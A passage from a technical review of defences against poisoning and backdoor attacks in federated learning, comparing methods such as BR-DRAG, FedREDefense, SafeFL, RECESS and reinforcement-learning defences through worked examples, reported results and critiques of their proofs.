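3. It rescales the update to the length of r and mixes it with r: v_i = (1 − λ_i)·(‖r‖ / ‖g_i‖)·g_i + λ_i·r.
4. It adds the plain average of the corrected updates v_i to the global model.

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 in their experiments, so λ_i ranges from 0 for an update in the same direction as r to 1 for one in the opposite direction. DRAG, a companion method for settings without attackers, uses a moving average of past global updates as its reference. Attackers could influence that average, which is why BR-DRAG needs clean data.

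The table applies BR-DRAG to the four clients from the FLTrust example, where the reference was (3, 4).

| Client update | Cosine with r | λ | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.5 | (3.5, 0.5) |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (50, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | (4.6, 0.8) |

The average is about (3.5, 2.3), close to FLTrust's (3.75, 2.5). But the possibly honest client that sent (4, −3) now has some influence, and the attacker that sent the reverse of the reference contributes a copy of the reference.

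With c = 0.5, an update whose cosine with r is x moves the model by (1 + x²)/2 times the length of r in the direction of r, and by

(1 + x)·√(1 − x²) / 2

times that length at right angles to it. The first quantity is never less than one half. As with FLTrust, a small enough step therefore lowers the loss if the reference is accurate.

The sideways push is greatest at an angle of 60 degrees, where it is 0.65 times the length of r. If the sideways parts of the honest updates cancel out, 20 attackers among 100 clients can push the global update sideways by 0.13 times the length of r, and 60 attackers can push it by 0.39. For FLTrust, with honest cosines of 0.5, these figures were 0.19 and 0.52. An attacker can choose the angle exactly because the published algorithm sends r to the clients along with the global model. The clients do not need r, since the server makes the correction.

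This protection makes the global model depend more on the server's own data. Suppose honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the reference, and 60% of clients reverse their updates. The reference then has 55% of the weight in the average, and any bias in the root dataset passes directly into the global model. FLTrust uses far fewer root examples and leaves its reference out of the average.

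### What the convergence result assumes

Xiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared gradient during training. The bound holds for non-convex losses, clients with different data, and any share of attackers. They assume that the clients' losses are smooth and that gradients on random batches are correct on average, with bounded variance. They also assume that the ratio of the reference's length to each honest update's length stays within fixed limits, and that honest updates do not, on average, point away from the reference.

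The analysis treats gradients on the root dataset as samples of the clients' overall gradient. The bound therefore has no term for the main difficulty in practice, which is that the root dataset may not represent the clients' data.

They conclude that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, as fast as without an attack. The theorem has two cases, and the first requires

c = 1 / (1 − x̄)

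where x̄ is the average cosine between the malicious updates and the reference. Since c must lie between 0.5 and 1 here, x̄ must lie between −1 and 0. This rules out attackers whose updates point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the reference. The server also cannot calculate x̄ without knowing who the attackers are, and the value of c used in the experiments fits only if every attacker sends the exact reverse of the reference.

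The second case allows other values of c under a further condition, but it adds this term to the bound:

σ²·|1 − c(1 − x̄)| / (χ·c·U·(1 − x̄))

σ² is the upper limit on the variance of the batch gradients, U is the number of local training steps and χ is a positive constant. The term does not contain the learning rate, so training for longer at a lower rate does not remove it. It is zero only when c = 1/(1 − x̄), which is the first case, so the claimed convergence rate does not follow for the second. The simpler argument from the forward movement of each corrected update supports BR-DRAG better, though it also needs an accurate reference.

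### How BR-DRAG compared with FLTrust

The experiments used EMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ten of 40 clients took part in each round and trained for five steps. In the main tests, 30% of the clients were malicious. They added noise, reversed their updates, flipped labels, or used the Min-Max or Min-Sum attack, both of which push an update as far as possible while keeping its distances to honest updates within the normal range.

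BR-DRAG was more accurate than FLTrust under all of these attacks. Xiao and colleagues report advantages of 13.4% and 9.8% in two CIFAR-10 tests with reversed updates. BR-DRAG also still converged when 60% of clients were malicious. On equal hardware, the server's extra work per round took 139% of a client's training time on CIFAR-10 and 153% on CIFAR-100, which most servers can handle.

The size of the root dataset complicates the comparison. It held 3,000 examples by default. Xiao and colleagues describe this as consistent with FLTrust, but FLTrust's default was 100. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are divided among 40 clients, the average client has about 1,250, less than half as many as the server. The baselines do not include a model trained on the root dataset alone, which would show how much the clients added.

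The FLTrust baseline may also be weaker than the original. The formula given for it in the experiments is

max(0, cos(g_i, r))·‖g_i‖·r / ‖r‖

which keeps the client's length and replaces its direction with that of the reference. FLTrust does the opposite. A baseline that followed this formula would learn from the clients only how far to move. Xiao and colleagues describe FLTrust correctly elsewhere, so the formula may be a misprint.

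A separate test replaced BR-DRAG's correction with FLTrust's trust scores and kept everything else the same. BR-DRAG's correction gave better results. But the variant with trust scores divided the weighted sum of client updates by the number of clients, whereas FLTrust divides it by the sum of the trust scores. Low scores therefore shortened the global update and probably slowed training.

Two further tests of BR-DRAG used a damaged root dataset. With noise in 5% of the root examples, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean ones. With every example of three classes removed, it lost accuracy but still did better than FLTrust with all the classes. The dataset for these tests is CIFAR-100 in the paper's text but CIFAR-10 in the caption of the results. The discrepancy matters because removing three of ten classes is a much more severe test than removing three of 100. The attackers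 in these tests only added noise, so the results do not show whether a careful attacker could exploit a biased reference.

### Turning updates or decoders into test data

A client's update depends on its data, so the server can try to infer the data from the update. In each round of *FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the server takes each client's update and searches for a dummy dataset that would account for it. The server measures the Wasserstein distance between these dummy datasets, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another. For the sets {1, 2} and {4, 5}, the distance is 3. The server excludes clients whose dummy datasets are exceptionally far from the others.

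Zhao and colleagues report that FedInv did significantly better than existing methods against stealthy attacks on highly non-IID data. Comparing dummy datasets may separate a crafted update from an honest one more clearly than comparing parameters. However, each client is still judged against the others, so a large enough group of attackers can make its own dummy datasets look normal. An honest client with rare data can also have an unusual dummy dataset.

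In FedGuard (2023), each client supplies a decoder, a network that generates examples resembling the client's own data. The server uses these decoders to produce validation data for testing the clients' models.

This lets attackers directly influence the test. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious, every decoder supplies an equal share of the test set, and the malicious decoders produce only sevens labelled as fives. A perfect honest model would score 70%. A malicious model that classifies every seven as a five, and everything else correctly, would score about 93%, because it would be wrong only on the honest clients' sevens. The server would need to check the decoders before trusting the test.

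*FedReview* (2024) avoids making test data by having randomly chosen clients measure the updates' loss on their own training data. The server then has to trust those clients' reports.

### Asking whether any data could produce an update

FedREDefense also works backwards from an update to data, but it only checks whether genuine training on some small dataset could have produced the update. It does not compare the reconstructed data with data from other clients. The server does the following for each participating client:

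1. It takes a small set of synthetic examples, typically ten, that it keeps for that client. At the client's first appearance, the inputs are random noise and the labels are zero.
2. It trains a copy of the current global model on these examples for N steps and records the resulting update ĝ.
3. It adjusts the examples, their labels and the learning rate to bring ĝ closer to the client's real update g.
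4. It repeats the second and third steps, stopping early if the reconstruction is already good enough.
5. It calculates the reconstruction error, ‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖². If this exceeds a fixed threshold, the server discards the update and expels the client permanently.

An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, while setting ĝ = 0 gives an error of 1. Xie and colleagues found that errors were typically between 0 and 0.3 for honest clients and between 0.7 and 1.0 for crafted updates. The autoencoders trained on earlier updates also measured reconstruction error, but they compared each update with patterns in other updates. Here the server needs neither examples of normal updates nor an honest majority.

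Crafted updates are hard to reproduce, perhaps because the images and labels contain far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has parameters. Ten grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ten numbers for each label, contain 7,940 numbers. If the model has 100,000 parameters, training on these images can produce only a thin slice of the space of possible updates. If that slice were flat and the crafted update pointed in a random direction, the best reconstruction would have an error of about 0.92. Real attacks are not random and the slice is curved, but the estimate falls within the reported range.

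With few parameters, the test cannot tell malicious updates from honest ones. Suppose the model has one parameter w, each client's loss is (w − a)², and one training step moves w halfway to a. The global model has w = 5. An honest client with a = 1 sends −2, which moves w to 3. An attacker with the same data reverses its update and sends +2. The server can reproduce that update exactly with a synthetic example at a = 9, so it accepts the attacker.

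The same gap exists for data poisoning in large models. A client that trains on flipped labels sends a genuine training result, and the server can adjust its synthetic labels to reproduce it. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their claims to model poisoning.

The adjustable learning rate could also weaken the test against the scaling attack. With a single training step (N = 1), a learning rate 100 times higher produces an update 100 times longer in the same direction. The server could then reconstruct a scaled update as accurately as the unscaled one. With more steps, the large early steps change the later gradients, which makes scaled updates harder to reconstruct.

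Attackers cannot influence the examples that the server uses to judge other clients, because each set depends only on one client's updates. An attacker could still shape its own set by training on a few false examples and sending the resulting update, which the server should be able to reconstruct. This tactic limits the attacker to updates that training can produce. Xie and colleagues tested their own adaptive attacks and found that evading FedREDefense made the attacks considerably weaker.

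The main experiments tested FedREDefense against seven model poisoning attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC, a larger collection of small photographs. They included cases with highly non-IID data and large numbers of malicious clients. FedREDefense identified every malicious client and excluded no honest ones in all scenarios, and it outperformed eight other defences.

The method requires a lot of computation because the server runs many rounds of simulated training for every client. Keeping the synthetic examples from one federated round to the next reduces this work, but assumes that each client's data change little. If an honest client's data suddenly changed, briefly adjusting the examples might not be enough, and the server would permanently expel the client.

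### Building one test set from the global model's path

SafeFL, by Dou and colleagues, uses similar mathematics to build a single test set for all clients. It relies on the path the global model takes early in training.

1. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with k-means, averages the largest group and stores the resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 synthetic examples. It then picks two stored models 15 rounds apart, trains the earlier one on the examples for 15 steps, and measures how far the result is from the later one.
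3. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce this distance, and repeats the process 5,000 to 10,000 times with randomly chosen pairs.
4. In every later round, it calculates the loss of each client's model on the finished examples, which it does not change again.
5. It groups the losses with a clustering algorithm called mean-shift and averages the models in the largest group.

This version is called SafeFL-CL. Suppose the global model in the one-parameter example has moved from 5 to 3 in one step. The server can explain this move with a synthetic example at a = 1. On that example, the honest client's model, at 3, has a loss of 4, and the attacker's model, at 7, has a loss of 36. SafeFL can therefore catch the attacker that FedREDefense accepted. But an honest client whose data fit a = 9 would also send a model at 7 and get the same loss. FedREDefense would correctly accept this client,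 while SafeFL could not distinguish it from the attacker.

SafeFL can also catch data poisoning, because a model trained on false labels should do badly on the shared test. SafeFL-CL detected label flipping on CIFAR-10 perfectly. A backdoor is harder to detect in principle, because the synthetic examples do not contain the attacker's trigger. If the backdoor leaves the model's other outputs unchanged, it may not raise the loss.

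Both clustering steps rely on a large honest group, and an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose k-means divides 100 clients into four groups, splitting the 70 honest ones into groups of 24, 23 and 23. If the other 30 are attackers that send near-copies of one model, they would form the largest group, and the server would build its test set from their path. Dou and colleagues tested with up to 40% malicious clients and consider higher shares impractical.

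An attacker could also reconstruct the test. The server sends every global model to the clients, so a client that takes part in the early rounds has the models the server uses to build its examples. It could generate similar examples and craft a harmful model with a low loss on them. The attack that Dou and colleagues call adaptive comes from a 2021 paper, so it could not have been designed with knowledge of SafeFL.

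### Detection results for SafeFL and FedREDefense

Dou and colleagues compared SafeFL with FedREDefense and other methods on five datasets, with 30% of clients malicious by default. The table gives the share of clients that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10, averaged over all rounds. With 30% of clients malicious, a server that flagged none would score 0.70.

| Attack | FedREDefense | SafeFL-CL |
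|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trim attack | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Scaling | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Trim attack and distributed backdoor together | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor together | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| The 2021 attack | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Under the distributed backdoor attack, the trigger worked on 49% of inputs with FedREDefense and 5% with SafeFL-CL. When each client had images of only three classes, SafeFL-CL still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly. This may be partly because each client took only one gradient step per round, which keeps an honest client's model close to the global one regardless of its data.

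The FedREDefense figures are far below the perfect detection that Xie and colleagues reported. The two teams share a member, Minghong Fang, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is less likely, but the new test is not independent. Training on one random batch per round may explain part of the difference, because the updates then vary more from round to round and the synthetic examples stored for each client fit them less well.

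Dou and colleagues also let flagged clients return in the next round, whereas the original FedREDefense expels them permanently. With no attackers, FedREDefense wrongly flagged an average of 22% of clients per round. Expulsion would remove 22% of all clients if the same ones were flagged every round, and more than 90% within ten rounds if the errors fell at random.

Some of SafeFL's reported results are also inconsistent with the rule that Dou and colleagues describe. A second version, SafeFL-ML, accepts only clients whose loss is no higher than the median, so it flags about half of them in every round. It could therefore classify at most about 50% of clients correctly without an attack, and about 80% when 30% are malicious. But the reported figures on CIFAR-10 are 94% without an attack and 89% to 95% under the six attacks.

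The published false positive and false negative rates also seem to be swapped. In one test, FLDetector is listed with a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70. Those rates would mean that it flagged every client, which would give an accuracy of only 0.30. An accuracy of 0.70 is what it would get by flagging nobody.

SafeFL-CL also depends on the choice of clustering algorithms. Under the Trim attack, its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.79 when mean-shift replaced k-means in the early rounds. When DBSCAN grouped the losses, accuracy was only 0.70. Dou and colleagues compared these options on the same dataset and attacks used for the main results, so the best choice against an unfamiliar attack remains uncertain.

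Creating the test set takes 75,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, but the server does this only once. Dou and colleagues report a modest increase in running time over FedAvg and up to 22.4 GB of extra storage. FedREDefense was the slowest method they tested.

### What reconstructed data reveal about clients

FedInv and FedREDefense have the server search for data that would explain a client's update. Gradient inversion attacks search for the same thing to recover private examples. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023) describes such an attack by a malicious client, who cannot see each update directly as the server can. The attack extracted training inputs in every scenario tested.

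The defences can work without a faithful copy of the client's data. FedREDefense uses about ten synthetic examples, roughly 2% of the size of a client's dataset, and they only have to reproduce the effect of training. They may look nothing like the client's images, but the procedure does not prevent a resemblance. The server also refines them every time the client takes part, so they can accumulate information over many rounds. A decoder like FedGuard's reveals more, because it is meant to generate examples like the client's own.

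BR-DRAG does not reconstruct any data, and its root dataset does not come from the clients. But like the other server-side methods described here, it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

SafeFL creates its examples from global models, which combine many clients' updates and which the clients already receive. This should reveal less about any one client than reconstructing its update would. But Dou and colleagues concede that storing and using a series of global models may expose sensitive information, and they suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them. At the noise level they highlight, this lowered the accuracy of plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.70.

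SafeFL's reported accuracy stayed close to that of FedAvg without noise. The reason is not obvious, since SafeFL averages the accepted models in the same way and all of them contain noise. The amount of privacy protection is also uncertain, because noise gives a formal guarantee only if there is a limit on how much one person's data can change what the client sends.

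## 2020 to 2026: Probing clients and training the defence in simulation

SafeFL and FedREDefense examine clients' updates after they arrive. In other defences, the server acts on its model of the clients by trying out different weights and observing the effect, sending clients test messages, or practising against simulated attackers before real training begins. Several of these defences use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

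### Learning whom to trust from the fall in loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action worked. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many steps.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian's GAAvernor*, applied this to the choice of weights for clients:

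- The state consists of the client updates, the current global model and the model's loss on a small server dataset.
- The action is a list of weights, one for each client, which are never negative and add up to 1.
- The reward is the fall in loss on the server's dataset after the server applies the weighted average, loss(w_t) − loss(w_(t+1)).

The policy is a small neural network that also takes the previous weights as input. Unlike Zeno, which scored each update separately, GAAvernor measures the effect of the combined update and learns from earlier rounds.

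Suppose the global model has one parameter, w, set to 5, and the loss on the server's only example is (w − 1)², or 16. One client's update would move w to 3 and another's would move it to 7. Weighting the clients equally leaves w at 5, so the reward is 0. Giving all the weight to the first client gives a reward of 12, and giving it all to the second gives −20, so the agent learns to favour the first. If the loss on the server's example were (w − 9)² instead, the two rewards would swap and the agent would learn to favour the second client.

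Pan and colleagues call the server's data a quasi-validation set because it only has to resemble the clients' data. In one test, ten clients held restaurant reviews from ten US states, and the server used fewer than ten reviews from another state.

Their theorem assumes a convex loss, IID client data and at least one client that is never malicious. It bounds how far the model's loss can remain above the minimum. Most of the bound shrinks as training continues, but one term does not:

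√2 · (largest possible loss) · √KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the server's examples differs from that of the clients' data. Pan and colleagues put it at around 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the term about 14% of the largest possible loss. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, and 14% of even that is 0.33. The theorem therefore allows a substantial error even when the two distributions are similar.

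When half the clients were malicious, Krum and the geometric median did no better than random guessing on the restaurant reviews. GAAvernor reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for averaging without an attack. It also withstood attackers who behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds to earn high weights and then attacked.

However, the malicious clients in these tests sent almost exactly 0.5 for every parameter, a crude attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the clients also shared the same training set. In another test, on healthcare records, the server had fewer than ten examples for a task with ten classes, so at least one class was always missing. Pan and colleagues recognised that an attacker could target a missing class, where the damage might not affect the reward.

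### How RECESS tests a client

*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that needs no server data. In a five-step test, the server sends each client a false global update and checks the response. Unlike FLDetector, which relies on ordinary rounds, RECESS creates the situation in which it observes the client.

1. The server takes the client's last update and rescales it to length 1.
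2. It adds noise to the first tenth of the values, which turns the update by about 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95 with the original).
3. It sends the result to the client as if it were the global update for that round.
4. The client applies it, trains on its own data and returns a new update g.
5. The server calculates the cosine c between the test update and g, and gives the client an abnormality score α. If c is negative, α = −c·‖g‖, and otherwise α = −c/‖g‖.

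The defence assumes that an honest client will continue in roughly the same direction, because its data have not changed. Each client starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts 0.1·α after a test. A client whose update has length 1 and points in exactly the opposite direction loses 0.1 per test, so the server excludes it after ten tests, or after two if the update has length 5. Scores rise only after a run of good results, such as ten in a row.

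In ordinary rounds, each client's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its trust score. This is lenient at first, because a client whose score has fallen almost to zero still has 37% of the weight of a client with a score of 1.

RECESS compares each client with itself, so an honest client with unusual data can pass, but a consistently harmful attacker can too. If a client always reverses its gradient, the server builds the test from a reversed gradient, and the client responds with another in much the same direction. The scaling attack also passes, because a very long update with a positive cosine has an α close to zero.

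Yan and colleagues argue that malicious updates vary more than honest ones because attackers calculate them from other clients' updates. Their proof incorrectly equates the variance of the largest of several distances with the largest of their individual variances. For example, if ten independent numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 0.083, but the largest of them has a variance of only 0.007.

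The formula also rewards very short updates. If a client responds in the expected direction with an update of length 0.01, its score can rise by about 10 in one test, which multiplies its relative weight by about 22,000. The published rule does not cap the score, so an attacker could build up a dominant weight before sending a harmful update.

### What RECESS achieved

In the main experiments, 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy when the attacker knew the honest clients' updates. The tailored attack is optimised against the server's aggregation rule.

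| Dataset and attack | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, tailored | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| FEMNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| FEMNIST, tailored | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| FEMNIST, Min-Max | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without an attack, FedAvg reached an accuracy of 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on FEMNIST. RECESS therefore prevented most of the drop in accuracy, and its advantage was largest against the strongest attacks.

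It also did better than FLDetector when clients' data differed. On CIFAR-10 with q = 0.8, it reached 60% accuracy under Fang and colleagues' attack, compared with 35% for FLDetector. Under Min-Max, the reported figures are 58% and 1.8%, but the 1.8% is doubtful because random guessing would give 10%.

RECESS gave little protection against consistent attacks. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 41% for FedAvg and 57% for FLTrust. The scaling attack's backdoor worked on every triggered image. When the server used the median instead of the weighted average, accuracy under label flipping rose to 61% and the backdoor stopped working. The comparison did not include the median alone, so it is unclear how much RECESS contributed.

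### When a client recognises the test

RECESS only works if malicious clients cannot tell a test from an ordinary round. Yan and colleagues tested an attacker that tries to do so. It estimates the real global update from the clients it controls, then checks whether the message it received is closer to this estimate or to its own last update. If the message looks like a test, the attacker responds honestly. (The paper prints the rule the other way round, which is probably a mistake, since an attacker that followed it would poison the tests and behave honestly otherwise.)

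The table gives accuracy on FEMNIST over 1,500 rounds of training, under the attack of Fang and colleagues.

| Number of tests | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Attack that tries to recognise tests | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Yan and colleagues say that ten tests are enough in most cases and that the adaptive attack has little effect on the final model. With ten tests, however, accuracy was only 0.35. It recovered with 200 tests, which take 13% of the rounds. An attacker that recognised every test could still have poisoned the other 87%, so the adaptive attacker must often have guessed wrong about which rounds were tests.

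Malicious clients have more reliable ways to recognise a test. In an ordinary round, every client receives the same global update, but in a test each receives a different one, so two malicious clients could detect the test by comparing their updates. The update's length may also reveal the test, because the published method always rescales the update to length 1. Yan and colleagues assume that malicious clients cooperate, but the attacker in this experiment neither compared updates nor checked their length.

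### Training a defence against simulated attackers

An agent that learns only during real training makes its early mistakes on the real model. In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) moved most of the learning into a simulation. They describe defence as a Stackelberg game in which the server, as leader, commits to a strategy and the attacker, as follower, then chooses the best response to it.

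For example, suppose the server can set a strict or loose limit on the length of updates, and an attacker can send long or short malicious updates. The model ends up with the following accuracy.

| Server's limit | Long malicious updates | Short malicious updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Loose | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If the attacker can choose either, a loose limit leads to 0.20 and a strict one to 0.55, so the server should be strict. If the server later learns that this attacker only ever sends short updates, it can loosen the limit and reach 0.70. Li and colleagues therefore look for a starting policy that the server can quickly adjust to the attacker it meets. Their objective is to choose the policy parameters θ that maximise

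E[ J_D(θ + η·∇J_D(τ), φ*(ξ), ξ) ]

J_D is the server's total reward over a training run, and ξ is the type of attack, which the server draws at random from a set it has prepared. The added term η·∇J_D(τ) adjusts the policy once, based on a record τ of play against an attacker of that type. φ*(ξ) is the attacker's best response to the adjusted policy.

The state is the global model. The server's action is three numbers that set the strength of the aggregation rule and of a defence applied to the finished model. The reward is the negative of the model's loss after both defences.

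To build the simulation, the server starts with 100 real examples for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10. It uses an image generator to produce more and divides them among simulated clients. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The server samples several types of attack.
2. It adjusts a copy of the current policy to each one.
3. It trains each simulated attacker against the adjusted policy.
4. It uses the results to improve the starting policy.

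When real training begins, the server continues to adjust the policy for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. It cannot measure the loss on clients' data, so it estimates the reward from its generated data, simulated backdoor triggers and data inferred from client updates by inversion. Li and colleagues report that the defence failed without either the simulated training or the later adjustment.

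### Results against fixed defences

Li and colleagues first tested a simpler version, meta-RL, which they trained against attackers with fixed strategies. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. Untargeted attackers controlled 10 clients, ordinary backdoor attackers 5, and distributed backdoor attackers 20. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over 500 rounds, then the backdoor success rate. NeuroClip limits the model's activations after training.

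| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| Untargeted (Fang and colleagues) | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.04 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.01 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.28 |
| Untargeted and distributed backdoor together | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.21 |

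Almost all of the benefit came from stopping backdoors, since FLTrust already withstood the untargeted attack. Meta-RL was clearly better than the fixed combination against two simultaneous attacks, where settings that suit one attack can interfere with the defence against the other. But the simulation had included every type of attack in the table, so these results show only how well the policy performs against types of attack it was trained on.

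### What the game guarantees

The main theorem is that training finds an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game, where neither side can gain much by changing its policy slightly. To halve the permitted error ε, the server needs four times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples per iteration, or 64 times as many samples in total.

The proof assumes that the attacker gains exactly when the server loses, which suits untargeted attacks. But the game bases the server's reward only on the model's loss on normal examples, so a backdoor attacker can succeed without reducing that reward.

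Another assumption makes the theorem nearly empty. It requires the server's reward to be at its maximum wherever a small change in the attacker's policy has no effect on that reward. In the proof, the attacker's best response is such a point, but the server's reward is at its minimum there because the two sides have opposite interests. The minimum must then equal the maximum, so the attacker's choice makes no difference. The condition may be misstated, but the proof uses it in the same form.

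Li and colleagues also bound how much the server's reward can change under an attack that was not in the simulation. The bound depends on how far the records of play under the new attack differ from those under the known ones. Small differences build up over a long training run. If an attacker does something new in 1% of rounds, chosen at random, it has a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 500 rounds. The two sets of records then hardly overlap, and the bound allows almost any change in the reward. The bound also assumes that the model responds to the same actions in the same way under the known and new attacks, so it does not cover errors in the simulated clients' data.

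### When the simulation is wrong

The experiments are more informative than the theory about how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks. The full defence, meta-SG, trains against attackers that also use reinforcement learning. It adapted quickly to the untargeted attack of Fang and colleagues, which was missing from its simulation, and did only slightly worse than a version trained against that attack. Meta-RL, which had trained only against attackers with fixed strategies, adapted slowly to a learning attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. Training against strong, flexible attackers therefore seems to transfer better to new attacks than training against a list of known methods.

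Backdoors were harder to defend against. Given the trigger, the target label and the clients' real data to train on, meta-SG removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. Given the label but not the trigger, it had to generate its own trigger, and the real one still worked on nearly 50% of images at the end of training. Given the trigger but not the label, it produced unstable results because the policy sometimes defended the wrong class. Inferring the clients' data and the trigger during real training gave much better results, but this requires the server to reconstruct private information.

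As in the original FLTrust tests, the server's real examples were a random sample of the clients' data, so the main results do not cover cases where the server's examples are unrepresentative of that data.

### A trust score controlled by a deep Q-network

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, used reinforcement learning to adjust trust scores over time. For each client, the server observes three signals:

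- the cosine between the client's model and the global model;
- how far the length of the client's update is from the median length;
- the change in accuracy on a small validation set when the server applies the update.

The server combines these signals over successive rounds into an estimated probability that the client is malicious. It then uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action, to choose whether to raise, lower or hold the client's trust score. This score sets the client's weight in the average.

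The reward increases with validation accuracy and with penalties for malicious clients. It decreases with penalties for honest clients and with the backdoor's success. A real server could not calculate this reward, because it does not know which clients are malicious or which trigger they use. The policy therefore has to learn in a simulation where the experimenter knows both.

Palit compared the network with three other policies on CIFAR-10, using ten clients, of which 20% were malicious and five took part in each round. The detection score is the chance that the server ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

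| Policy | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Linear Q-learning | 16% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Policy gradient | 16% | 27% | 0.51 |
| Random actions | 16% | 36% | 0.51 |

The deep Q-network's large gain in accuracy does not show that it stopped the attack. A backdoor alone would not normally reduce accuracy to 16%, so the simpler policies probably disrupted training themselves, and the deep Q-network may have done better mainly because it interfered less. Palit did not include FedAvg or FLTrust in this comparison.

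Protection also weakened during training. In a separate run of the same defence, backdoor success rose from 1% in the first round to 43% in the fiftieth. The detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 over the same rounds. Without the validation signal, backdoor success was 45%, and with only the cosine it was 47%. Accuracy stayed at 62% in both cases. Palit acknowledges that the simulator leaves out much of the complexity of real deployments.

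### Which errors the server could notice

When a reward comes from unrepresentative data, the server may get no warning that the reward is misleading. In the one-parameter example with the server's data at 9, the loss falls steadily as the agent gives more weight to the wrong client. This can happen without an attacker, and the server would need examples from a different source to correct it, because more from the same source would not help.

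If a malicious client recognises a test and answers it honestly, it gets an honest client's score, so this error is just as hard to detect. But this error requires the attacker to recognise the test and adapt to it, which the server can make harder by varying the length of its tests and sending the same test to many clients. RECESS has no clean data for checking whether the global model is getting worse while every client passes.

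A server can leave a known attack out of the simulation, as Li and colleagues did, to estimate in advance how much worse the defence would perform against an attack it wasn't trained on. The estimate is a poor guide to attacks unlike any the server knows. Adjusting the policy during real training can make up for some gaps in the simulation, but the adjustment relies on a reward estimated from the server's data, which may not contain the attacker's trigger.

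## 2022 to 2026: Attacks that adapt to the server's model, and independent tests

Most of the results so far come from each defence's designers, who also chose the attacks. Later studies retested FLTrust and FLDetector and reached conflicting conclusions. FLTrust ranked first in a large benchmark, yet one attack reduced its model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. FLDetector caught every malicious client in some tests and none in others.

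### FLTrust in a common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the designers of FLDetector) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions in their 2025 benchmark, *SoK*. Of these defences, only FLTrust compares clients with an update computed from clean data held by the server.

In eight of the attacks, malicious clients send crafted updates, ranging from random noise to the Krum attack of Fang and colleagues and the Min-Max attack. The table gives the average accuracy over these eight, in per cent. "One step" means that clients send a single gradient per round, and "several steps" means that they train for longer before sending an update. DnC is a rule that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates stand out along it.

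| Dataset and setting | FedAvg | Median | DnC | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID, one step | 71.2 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| MNIST, non-IID, one step | 47.0 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 88.3 |
| MNIST, IID, several steps | 75.1 | 85.9 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| MNIST, non-IID, several steps | 56.5 | 59.7 | 74.5 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID, one step | 57.4 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, one step | 51.1 | 61.0 | 52.3 | 69.3 |
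| CIFAR-10, IID, several steps | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, several steps | 56.8 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 70.8 |

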